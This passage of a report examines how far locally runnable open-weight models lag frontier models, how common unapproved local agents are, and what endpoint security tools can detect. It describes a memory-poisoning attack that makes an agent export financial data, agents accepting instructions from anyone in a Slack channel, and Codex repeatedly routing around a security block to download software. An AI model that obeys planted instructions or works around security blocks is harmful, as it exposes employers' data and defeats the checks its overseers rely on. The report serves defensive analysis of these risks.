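The model with the second-smallest file did best, and the one with the largest file, which Ivanov had to compress to about 2 bits per parameter, came third. Buying more memory therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent. Six tasks are too few to settle the ranking, though, and gpt-oss-120b had looked like the clear winner after one run of each task.

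### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025 Epoch AI published an estimate of how far models that fit on one gaming graphics card trail the best models overall. Epoch AI set the size limit at 28 billion parameters for the older RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, then collected scores for the best open-weight models within those limits. It fitted one trend line to these scores and another to the scores of the leading models, and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

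| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between answers) | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite) | 6.3 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, an LG model that fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025. The four measures are not independent, because the composite index included both sets of exam questions. The first three test answers to questions, whereas an agent has to choose actions, use tools and recover from mistakes. The "6 to 12 months" result is therefore better evidence about local chatbots than about local agents.

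The 2025 estimate is old, but later evidence on small models mostly agrees with it. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing company that runs the composite index, found that small open-weight models answering without extended reasoning matched the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year before. In August, Artificial Analysis's page *Qwen3.8 27B* ranked that model first among 135 open-weight models of similar size, with 52 points against a median of 9. The model generated 160 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 43 million, which makes a big difference on a home computer, where each token takes noticeable time.

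Alibaba's own results imply that models a personal computer can run lag frontier models by about six months on agent tasks. 智东西 reported that Qwen3.8-27B beat Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on some tests, including one of software engineering and one of operating a desktop computer. 智东西 also relayed a caution that most of these scores came from Alibaba itself.

Small models' scores on the Intelligence Index have since dropped sharply because Artificial Analysis changed the tests. In December, it reported 11 points for MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a new model with 15 billion parameters, and 14 for a rival with 36 billion. These scores are not comparable with the 52 from August.

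### Open-weight models of any size

In an estimate published in May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models of any size about four months behind the best closed models, whose weights stay with their developers. Most leading open-weight models do not fit on a laptop, so four months is roughly how long a company with its own servers would wait for a given capability. This estimate shouldn't be added to the 6 to 12 months for gaming cards, because both are measured from the leading models.

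The method uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It repeated the comparison on many resampled versions of the data and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of them.

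That standard is generous. Requiring the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher raises the lag to six months. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, from 3 December. It uses another composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, on which the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

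These lags grow each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. The lag at release is therefore smaller than the average over every day, even with the same scores.

Raschka's figures are also for flagship models. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* ranks Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini highest on the same index among models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. Both are much closer to what a person could run at home than Kimi or Ergo.

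### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks, either deliberately or by accident when the questions leak into its training text. Epoch AI thinks small open-weight models are especially likely to be tuned this way, so the lag in real use may be longer than 6 to 12 months.

Benchmarks with unpublished questions provide a check on results from public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis, compared open-weight and closed models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

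The recent gap was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This supports the suspicion about tuning, although two other problems could have made the private gap look too large. Evaluators often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one private benchmark, which may have raised its models' results.

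The analysis nevertheless suggests that the gap on real work is probably larger than the benchmarks show. Closed laboratories have more paying business customers and so get more feedback from actual use, while benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. This is plausible, but the 17 benchmarks can't confirm it.

All these comparisons start from the date a closed model became public, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If so, home computers are further behind the best existing models than the comparisons show, but no further behind the best models their owners could pay to use.

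### Long tasks on consumer hardware

Long agent tasks are the most relevant test for this subject, but most published results come from large models on servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. At the current rate of progress, this means they manage tasks about 57% as long, or roughly seven hours when a closed model manages twelve.

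Small differences in reliability have large effects over a long task. In Ivanov's test, Qwen3.8-27B passed 28 of 30 attempts (93%) and gpt-oss-120b passed 26 of 30 (87%). If an agent needed 20 such steps in a row and could not correct errors, it would finish about 25% of its tasks with Qwen, or (28/30)^20, and about 6% with gpt-oss, or (26/30)^20. Real agents can notice a failed test and try again, so the decline is less steep for them.

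Repeated attempts can make up for some of a small model's weakness. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model with eight parallel attempts matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model with one, while using less memory, time and energy. The method suits a home computer because no other customers are waiting for the hardware. It works well for coding, where the agent can test each attempt and keep one that passes, but is much less useful for sending an email, which the agent cannot take back.

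Time is the other obstacle. Artificial Analysis reports that K2 Horizon MoVA, the 36-billion-parameter model above, writes about 96,000 tokens for each task in its index. At the speeds Ivanov measured, generating these would take about 18 minutes with a mixture-of-experts model of similar design and 52 minutes with Qwen3.8-27B. Willison waited 21 minutes for a single drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. These delays are annoying for someone waiting at the keyboard but matter little for a job that runs overnight, when nobody is watching the agent.

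People who use local agents for work report mixed results. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, describes running models with 27 and 35 billion parameters on a professional graphics card in a small software business. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still does not trust the models to work unsupervised. They get stuck in endless loops and invent facts, most often when they have been heavily quantized to fit on a consumer card.

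*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) is more favourable to local models, but it measured answers to single queries, which are easier than long tasks. It found that local models could handle 88.7% of queries if each query went to the most suitable of more than 20 models. To achieve this, a person would have to keep many models on disk and know in advance which one to use for each query. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled about 72%.

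### What a lag means for oversight

When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, regulators and security teams can expect open-weight models to have it some months later, and models that fit on a gaming graphics card some time after that. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this lag "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models.

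In July 2026, AISI measured the warning period for hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it used few simulated networks, but the result is consistent with open-weight models falling further behind on long tasks.

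In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result for the newer GLM-5.3. The warning time has not been stable, though. AISI's estimate shrank from the 6 to 10 months it had found through most of 2025, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the general gap had grown since January 2025. A regulator who plans on a fixed number of months could easily misjudge how much warning they will have.

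An agent's abilities also matter more than its ranking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 attacked six versions of the Firefox browser. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks from them for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the leading models, but anyone using those versions would still have been vulnerable to its attacks.

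A model's rank still matters where attackers and defenders compete, since a defender with a stronger model may find a flaw first. In the Firefox test, the defenders had already found the flaws and written fixes, but they needed to deliver the fixes faster.

GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop, so the Firefox result does not show that a fully local agent on a personal computer can do the same. Closed models were at GLM-5.3's level in about spring 2026. Adding the 6-to-12-month lag that Epoch AI found gives a rough forecast that a model on a gaming card could reach that level between late 2026 and spring 2027. It will probably take longer, because Epoch AI measured that lag mostly on question-answering tests, and hacking a browser is a long agent task.

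Models that run on a personal computer can already cause many of the harms an employer worries about, so there is no warning period left for those harms. An agent doesn't need a leading model to read a folder, query a sales database and send the result to the wrong person. A weak model may even be more likely to do this by accident, given the loops and invented facts that Ellis describes. A local model's weakness limits what a malicious user can do with the agent, but it doesn't make the agent stay within its instructions.

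The quality gap between local and hosted models preserves some oversight, because people who want an agent to work reliably for hours have good reason to pay for a hosted model, whose provider receives every request. But confidentiality can outweigh that reason. McNulty and Copeland (2026) explain in *How Caktus Runs and Uses Local Models* that their software firm built a workstation with two high-end graphics cards partly because some clients forbid outside AI services. The firm runs agents with unrestricted permissions only in isolated virtual machines, away from client code and data.

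## Surveys and internet scans of how many people run local agents

Fully local agents escape the most oversight, so it matters how many people use them at work. A researcher counting the unapproved ones would have to establish that each program takes actions, runs its model on the user's own hardware, and is used for an employer's work without approval. Surveys, internet scans and security companies' customer records each cover some of these points. All of this evidence concerns hidden use, not overstepping.

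### What workers and security leaders report

Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reported in February 2026 that 29% of employees had used unsanctioned AI agents for work. The headline of Microsoft's press release rounded this to "nearly one in three employees". According to Digital Today's *Microsoft report warns of double-agent risks as AI agents spread*, the figure is based on employees' own answers.

Microsoft's 29% figure comes from a survey of data security professionals, not ordinary employees, according to a footnote in its *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*. The research agency Hypothesis Group questioned 1,725 of these professionals for Microsoft between 16 July and 11 August 2025. Microsoft's main report on the survey, *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), says they were senior decision-makers at companies with at least 500 staff in ten countries, with none from government,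 education or non-profits. That report includes neither the 29% figure nor the question behind it, so it is unclear whether the respondents were guessing or counting agents that their tools had found.

The 29% figure is a poor measure of hidden use whether security leaders guessed or counted, because they can't see hidden use and any count leaves out what their tools missed. The survey also ended about three months before Steinberger first released OpenClaw, so it can't reflect the wave of installations in early 2026.

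The polling company Censuswide questioned 2,003 British employees for Microsoft in October 2025. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work and that 51% did so every week. The most common use, at 49%, was drafting and answering workplace messages, which requires only a chatbot. Microsoft benefits from a high number because it sells approved AI tools to employers, though that doesn't make the number wrong. The category "unapproved consumer AI tools" is also broad, so an employee who typed one question into a free chatbot would be counted in the 71%.

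The security news site Cybernews surveyed 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025. Nanji's summary of the results, *The Use of Unapproved AI Tools by Employees*, reports that 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved, and 57% said their direct manager knew about this and supported it. The summary doesn't specify whether the 57% is a share of all respondents or only of those using unapproved tools. If it is the latter, about 34% of all respondents used unapproved tools with their manager's support and about 25% used them without it.

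Agent use that a manager supports is not hidden from the employer and is under some human supervision, but it is outside technical oversight. The manager can ask what the tool is for, notice bad results and tell the employee to stop. But a manager usually has no record of the commands an agent runs and may not realise that it can open every file the employee can. The security team would understand this, but perhaps nobody has told them about the agent. A manager's support could also affect who is legally responsible. In the earlier example of the German recruiter, the company would find it much harder to deny that she used the agent "under its authority" if her manager had encouraged it.

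The most recent of these surveys is Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (March 2026). The research firm Apprize360 asked 492 knowledge workers in seven countries whether they had ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval from their IT or security team. Of these workers, 52% had, and 24% did so regularly. Among 292 executives, 90% were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools. Okta, which sells software for managing the identities of people and AI agents, concludes that executives are overconfident.

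They may well be, but the two answers don't contradict each other. An employer can see a tool it hasn't approved, for example when an employee opens a chatbot's website on a managed laptop. The 52% is also a share of AI users only, because every worker in the sample had used AI in the previous three months.

The results depend heavily on wording and sampling. Okta found that 55% of the British workers it surveyed had used unapproved tools, compared with 71% in Microsoft's survey five months earlier. Okta's figure should have been higher, because it surveyed only AI users. Its lowest results were 31% in France and 32% in Germany, but each country supplied only 10% of the respondents. If the workers were split by country in the same proportions as the whole sample, each figure comes from about 50 people and has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points.

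None of the four surveys published results that separate programs on a worker's computer from websites. Okta asked about agents, and 68% of workers used them, but the examples in its questions were Microsoft Copilot, Zendesk AI and Salesforce Einstein, which are all hosted services. These surveys are decent evidence that unapproved AI use is common in offices, at least in the English-speaking countries, but they provide almost no evidence about local agents.

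### Internet scans for Ollama

Internet scans can find local models without surveying the people who run them. A scanner tries to connect to every public internet address on the port that a program normally uses, then checks whether the reply is typical of that program. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on the user's own hardware, normally uses port 11434 and has no built-in login, so it is easy to recognise.

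*Silent Brothers* describes a joint study by Censys, which maps the internet, and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once.

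The 175,000 figure is a running total, so it is much larger than the number of machines online at any one time. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned for Ollama every day for a year, starting in February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses in total, but an average of 13,254 on any one day. Half of the addresses appeared on five days or fewer, and about 770 new ones replaced a similar number of old ones each day. Internet providers and cloud companies often reassign addresses, so one computer may account for several addresses.

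SentinelOne also found that over 48% of hosts advertised support for tool use, and described the most persistent hosts as "configured for action". This is weak evidence that the hosts run agents, because Ollama supplies only the model and the scan could not detect whether a runtime was attached to execute its tool calls.

The choice of models is another reason for doubt. In Xu and colleagues' data, the most common model was smollm2:135m, with 135 million parameters. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 of the roughly 15,000 machines reachable each day. The models that Ivanov and Ellis tested for programming work had at least 27 billion parameters, 200 times as many. A model as small as smollm2:135m is useful for checking that an installation works, but it could hardly manage someone's email.

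Estimates of how many of these machines are in people's homes vary widely. When SentinelOne sorted the hosts by type of network, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home broadband. When it grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, large cloud companies accounted for 32%, as did telecom and residential networks. Between 16% and 19% of hosts had no label, depending on the method.

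Xu and colleagues classified Ollama servers by the names that network operators register for their addresses. Only 43% of the addresses had one. Of these, 57% had names typical of cloud and hosting companies, 14.5% had names typical of home connections and 7.7% belonged to other telecom customers. Home connections made up 8.5% of the addresses seen on a single day but only 1.1% of those seen on more than 180 days. The Ollama servers that stay reachable at the same address for months are therefore mostly not personal computers. This may be because home machines are switched on only some of the time or because their addresses change.

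Both studies miss most ordinary laptops because Ollama, when installed directly on a computer, accepts connections only from that computer. The standard instructions for running it in Docker, a common setup on servers, open it to every network the machine is on. Home routers also block most incoming connections unless the owner changes a setting. Xu and colleagues list further gaps, including machines behind firewalls and those using a different port. An employee using Ollama's default settings on her laptop would not appear in either count, even if she ran a fully local agent all day.

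Scans can also count machines that nobody uses, such as decoys. For *OllamaDrama* (2026), researchers ran four decoy Ollama servers from June to September 2026 to attract attackers, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Four decoys would barely change a count of thousands, but other researchers and security companies may run their own.

### Counts of exposed OpenClaw installations

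A scan for OpenClaw at least finds agents, not just models. OpenClaw's gateway has a control page that people open in a browser, normally on port 18789. Security companies began looking for these pages as soon as the program became popular. Their results appear in Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, and Cruz's post for the security-ratings company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Later totals appear in Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), Li, Shu and colleagues' *ASTELD* (2026), and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

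| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed installations | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages with either of the program's two earlier names in the title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | Over 30,000 | Running total from daily scans of the normal port |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000 | First 24 hours of scanning |
| 12 February | Constantinescu | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's updated total |
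| Late March | Li and colleagues | Over 500,000 | "Live checks" |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | 63,070 | Censys records from the previous day or so, on four ports |

Some of the variation is real growth. Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week at the end of January. The total also depends on whether a scan counts installations or internet addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives SecurityScorecard's early total as 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses, so counting addresses would have given a total 29% lower.

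How a scanner recognises the program can matter even more. Censys searched for page titles containing "Moltbot" or "Clawdbot", and may have missed copies installed under the new name in the last two days of January. CyberDesserts warns that two methods of recognising OpenClaw can give counts that differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day. Some scanners count only machines whose reply names the software, while others also recognise it from web-page headers and certificates.

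The two totals from late March are the hardest to reconcile. The higher one, 500,000, appears to come from an interview summarised by the news site Claw Times, in which an executive of the security company Cato Networks looked up the number on Censys and compared it with 230,000 a week earlier. CyberDesserts also used Censys, within days of that lookup, and found 63,070, about an eighth as many. Its published search required a particular port, a software label and a recent scan. A broader search that included old records or other ports could return far more. The lower figure is more trustworthy because other people can check how CyberDesserts got it.

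CyberDesserts compares its own total with the 135,000 from February and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks, as owners responded to security warnings. Some owners probably did respond, but the two totals come from different companies' scanners, so the size of the fall is uncertain. CyberDesserts also points out that when an owner closes the port, the agent disappears from the count but keeps running with the same permissions.

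Most of these installations are probably not on endpoints. Cruz considers rented cloud servers the most common setup, partly because online influencers recommend them, and about half of the machines in CyberDesserts' count were on the networks of three Chinese cloud companies. On a laptop, OpenClaw normally accepts connections only from the laptop itself. People who want to reach it from elsewhere can use a private tunnel, which also hides it from internet scans. The counts therefore measure how many people expose an agent's control page to the open internet, which is a serious security mistake, not how many run an agent on a work computer.

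Cruz matched some addresses to the organizations that own them and found OpenClaw in healthcare, finance, government and insurance. This is the best evidence from any of the scans that people run it inside workplaces. The largest group was the technology sector, but that includes hosting companies, whose customers could be anyone. A scan of the control page also doesn't show where the model runs, so these totals mix agents that use hosted models with any that are fully local.

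### The "22%" figure and other customer records

Articles about OpenClaw in the workplace often cite a figure of 22% from Token Security, a company that sells tools for controlling what AI agents can access. After less than a week of analysis, Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, reported that 22% of Token Security's customers had employees actively using Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. The page is now dated October 2026, but the figure is from January. Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, repeated it on 29 January and correctly described it as a share of customer organisations.

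Other writers soon used Balilti's 22% figure for things Balilti had not measured. Business of Tech (2026) reported on 2 February that about 22% of employees at the customer companies were using OpenClaw. The Biggish's *OpenClaw's security flaws expose enterprise risk* says in a headline that 22% of deployments were unauthorized.

The difference between companies and employees is enormous. Suppose every customer had 1,000 employees, and each employee had the same small probability p of using the program, independently of the others. The chance that a company had at least one user would be:

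1 − (1 − p)^1000

This equals 22% when p is about 0.025%, or one employee in 4,000. The true share was probably higher, because people tend to pick up new tools from colleagues. But the published figure would be the same whether a company had one user or a hundred.

Balilti doesn't state how many customers Token Security has, so 22% could mean 11 companies out of 50 or 110 out of 500. Companies that buy security tools for AI agents are also likely to use more agents than most. And the count took place in the week OpenClaw became famous, when many people were presumably trying it out for a few days.

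Token Security's detection method is more encouraging for employers. According to Balilti, the company looks for links between corporate accounts and outside services, such as an app with access to the employer's Slack. This could reveal an agent on an employee's home computer, but not one that works only with local files and has no connection to a corporate account.

Netskope, which inspects its customers' internet traffic, reports local tools separately from web-based ones. In May 2025, 34% of its customer organizations had people using programs that run or connect to models, such as Ollama and LM Studio, and 33% had people using Ollama. In 5.5% of organizations, people were running agents built with popular programming frameworks on the organization's own equipment, which includes servers as well as laptops. Netskope notes that the models behind these agents could be running anywhere.

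These figures are also shares of organizations, which can be misleading. Netskope found, for example, that people in 67% of organizations downloaded material from Hugging Face, but on average they made up only 0.3% of an organization's users.

Local agents with hosted models have since become much more common. Netskope found Anthropic's Claude Code in 75% of organizations and OpenAI's Codex in 58%, up from negligible levels a year earlier (Canzanese, 2026, *Beyond Shadow AI*). Both are programming agents that developers commonly run on their own machines. Many employers have approved them, so this growth is not necessarily hidden use, but it shows that local agents are now ordinary workplace software.

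Netskope's records show much less AI use than the surveys do. In May 2025, Netskope found that an average of 7.6% of people in each organization used hosted AI apps in a month, whether approved or not. Three months later, 59% of the Americans in the Cybernews survey said they used unapproved ones. The two measures differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Employees may be using AI mostly on phones and home computers that Netskope can't observe, or people who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on AI. Both are probably true to some extent. If the first accounts for much of the gap, an employer that relies on its own network records will greatly underestimate how much AI its staff use.

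Fully local agents are especially hard to detect from network records. Netskope recognises Ollama by the label the program attaches to its web requests, such as those it sends to download a model. If an employee downloaded the model at home and her prompts stay on the laptop, Netskope might have nothing to detect.

### How many fully local agents people use for work

None of these sources establishes all four of the facts needed to count a fully local agent that someone uses for work without approval.

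| Evidence | Takes actions | Model on the user's hardware | Work for an employer | Unapproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee surveys | Not separated from chatbots | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Ollama scans | Unknown | Yes, or on a rented server | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenClaw scans | Yes | Unknown | Only where the network's owner is known | Unknown |
| Token Security's 22% | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
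| Netskope's records | For agent frameworks and programming agents | For some programs, such as Ollama | Probably | Unknown for local tools |

Multiplying the results together would not solve this. For example, we can't estimate that 20% of workers run unapproved local models by multiplying the 59% of Americans who use unapproved tools by the 34% of organizations with local model programs. The percentages describe different populations, people and organizations, and nothing suggests that the two are independent.

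Netskope's data gives a rough upper limit on how many of its customers had fully local agents built with the popular frameworks in May 2025. Any that it detected are among the framework agents it found on customers' own equipment, so they were present at no more than 5.5% of customers. This limit excludes agents that produced no recognisable traffic, and it predates OpenClaw and the small models that made local agents much more capable in 2026.

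Some people certainly use fully local agents for work. The software firm that McNulty and Copeland describe knowingly runs agents on its own workstation. Fully local agents are probably a small minority of all local agents, given the advantages of hosted models and how quickly Claude Code and Codex have spread. The evidence doesn't support a number, since a worldwide total of ten thousand or of a million would be consistent with every survey and scan above.

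An employer could get a much better estimate of how many people run local agents on its managed laptops by checking each one for both an agent's runtime and a program that serves a local model. It would still have to ask employees about their home computers.

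## What endpoint security tools can see and stop

Many employers already have software that could check their managed laptops for agents. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what happens on a device, and mobile device management (MDM) software controls the device's settings. Vendors designed both before agents became common, so the records usually show what a program did, but not who wanted it done or why.

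### How EDR and MDM work

An EDR product installs a small program called a sensor on each device. The operating system notifies the sensor of each event, and the sensor sends a record to a central store. In February 2026, Microsoft published search queries for finding OpenClaw in the records of its EDR product, Defender. For each new process, an analyst can look up the time, the device, the user account, the program's name and folder, the full command and the process that started it. Other tables hold file changes and network connections.

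The product compares these events with rules and with models of normal behavior. A rule describes a technique that attackers use, such as making a document editor start a command shell. A model of normal behavior flags events that are unusual for a particular user or device, such as programming tools running on a payroll clerk's laptop. When an event matches a rule or is flagged as unusual, the product may log it without alerting anyone, alert an analyst or stop the process. Analysts can also cut a device off from the network while they investigate.

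MDM deals with a device's condition more than with individual events. Once a device is enrolled, a management server has authority over it. The device regularly contacts the server to collect its settings and report its state, including its operating system version, disk encryption and installed applications. Administrators can set lists of permitted applications. They can also block a device from signing in to company services if its report shows that it breaks the rules, until its user fixes the problem.

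### A harmless session, event by event

Suppose a developer on a managed laptop asks Claude Code to fix a date calculation in her company's invoicing program, and nothing goes wrong. The table shows what EDR and MDM would typically record, though products and settings vary.

| Event | EDR | MDM | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| She starts the agent | The program, account, time and the terminal that started it | The application, if its inventory covers that kind of installation | Why she started it |
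| She types her request | An encrypted connection to the model provider | Nothing | The request |
| The agent reads the invoicing code | Usually nothing, because ordinary file reads are too numerous to log | Nothing | Which code went to the provider |
| It runs the tests | A shell and a test program, with their commands, under the agent's process | Nothing | What the agent concluded from the results |
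| It installs a missing code library | The command, a connection to a public package site and the new files | Usually nothing | Whether she wanted the library |
| It edits the faulty file | The file's name and the program that changed it | Nothing | The reason for the change |
| It asks to submit the fix and she agrees | Nothing | Nothing | Her approval |
| It sends the fix to the company's code server | The command and the connection | Nothing | Whether she read the fix first |

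An investigator could use the EDR column to work out which commands ran and which files changed. The agent's own session files on the laptop contain much of the missing information, but EDR does not normally collect them.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the user's request matters. A user asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, and the agent reads the user's SSH keys (files that grant access to servers) and then contacts a website. EDR may record both actions, but an analyst would need the request to tell whether they were justified, because an agent asked to update a website might have a good reason to do the same things.

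EDR is also weak on actions whose effects come later. IMDA describes an attacker who plants two instructions in an agent's memory at different times. The first is to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and the second is to export any such collection to an external backup. When the owner next asks for a financial report, the agent sends the data out. EDR might record the two memory changes, but only as ordinary edits to a text file.

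### Telling an agent from its user

An agent normally runs under its user's account, so the account name on a record doesn't show which of them acted. The chain of processes can help tell them apart. In the session above, EDR shows the agent's program starting the test program, which is good evidence that the agent issued the command. The evidence is weaker when an agent runs inside a code editor, because the editor also starts shells for commands that the developer types. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) adds that a digital signature on the editor identifies its publisher but doesn't help an analyst work out what an agent inside it is doing.

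Even a clear chain of processes doesn't show whose instruction the agent followed. IMDA warns that OpenClaw, once connected to a shared Slack channel, may accept instructions from anyone in that channel. A database query under an employee's name could come from the employee, her agent doing what she asked, her agent making a mistake, or a colleague who sent the agent a message.

An employer that attributes every command to the account holder could unfairly punish someone for an action her agent took without her asking. An employee who deliberately copied a customer list could also blame her agent, and the EDR record might not be enough to disprove her claim.

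Uber dealt with this by collecting the missing text. The system that Li and colleagues describe has reached more than 7,200 of the company's computers and processes over 10,000 agent sessions a day. Once an hour, its sensor reads the files where three programming tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) store their conversations. It reconstructs each session from the user's prompt, the agent's written reasoning and the tool calls. A language model screens the sessions, and a second model examines the suspicious ones using company policies and the source code of the tools involved.

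Even with the prompts, the alerts were not easy to judge. Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless (mostly the company's own security testers) and 49% were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from long sessions with large amounts of code. On a benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 260 harmless tasks and 42 attacks, the system raised no false alarms and caught 28 of the attacks. But it caught only one of the five attacks that abused permissions, the category closest to an agent misusing access it already has.

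An hourly check is also too slow to prevent some harm. Uber found hundreds of passwords and keys that staff had accidentally shared outside the company through agents, but often too late to keep them secret. It then added a simpler check that runs before a prompt leaves the computer and can block it. Of the 212 credentials this check flagged, 206 were genuine.

### The case that existing tools are enough

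Security companies have a fairly good case that existing tools can handle a well-known agent on a managed device. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026) describes how the company's customers can search their managed devices for OpenClaw's packages and list every installation. Analysts can then use the process tree to see which system tools the agent started. A removal script for Windows, macOS and Linux stops the agent, uninstalls it and deletes its scheduled tasks and settings folders.

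OpenClaw normally keeps its transcripts in the same folder as its settings, so an employer that runs the removal script before copying the folder could destroy the best record of what the agent did.

When an employee logs in, Okta's program on the device looks for signs of OpenClaw. If it finds them, the employer can refuse the login, block only the most sensitive applications or notify an administrator. Okta's sample check for Macs counts matches in places such as running processes, known folders and installed packages, and flags a device with more than two matches. Okta concedes that many of these matches depend on names, which can change. Matching on names can also cause false alarms, since a developer with three programs open on files named "openclaw" could in principle trigger the check without having installed the agent.

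McKerchar, the chief information security officer of Sophos, writes in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that blocking OpenClaw "should be possible for most organizations with a reasonably mature control environment". Sophos has added a detection for OpenClaw to its products.

All three companies sell the products they describe, and none reports how often its checks miss an agent. Their claims are still believable for OpenClaw, which has a distinctive name and uses standard folders and ports. An employer that bans it can probably find most copies on its managed laptops. Finding every kind of agent, or judging what an approved one is doing, is much harder.

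### Where existing tools fall short

None of these tools covers unmanaged devices, such as most home computers, so for those devices the employer has only the logs of its own services.

Developers are difficult to supervise even on managed laptops, because their job involves installing packages and running unfamiliar scripts, and some have administrator rights. A strict list of permitted applications would interrupt a lot of legitimate work. Canale and Soulis designed their detector for well-meaning employees who aren't hiding anything, because they don't expect any endpoint detector to defeat a determined user who administers the machine.

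Agents can also look like attackers to security software. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* counts the Windows machines on which its software blocked something an AI agent had started during one week in June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of these blocks, and rules against running suspicious code for 28.8%. The percentages don't measure how often agents set off any rule, and Sophos describes the data as a first pass. In one case, a browser-automation skill used by Claude Code was decrypting saved browser data, almost certainly for a harmless purpose.

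In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python programming language from its official website using a Windows utility that attackers often misuse. Sophos' software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to a second utility, which the software also blocked. The download was legitimate, but trying another route after a block is one sign analysts use to recognise a human attacker. It's debatable whether Codex overstepped, because it kept trying to get around the block but may not have been told that the block was deliberate.

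Security teams can exempt known agents from such rules, but an attacker who takes over an exempt agent through prompt injection might also bypass them. If teams leave the rules unchanged, they will interrupt some harmless work and have more alerts to investigate. Sophos expects to adjust some rules and keep others, because reading stored passwords is risky whether a person or an agent does it.

Elastic, another security company, explains why these alerts take time to investigate. The agent is a signed product that developers use all day, but the commands it starts can resemble a serious attack. On one Mac, shells running under Claude Code scripted a login, opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a program that would start automatically. An analyst can't dismiss this activity just because Claude Code is a trusted product.

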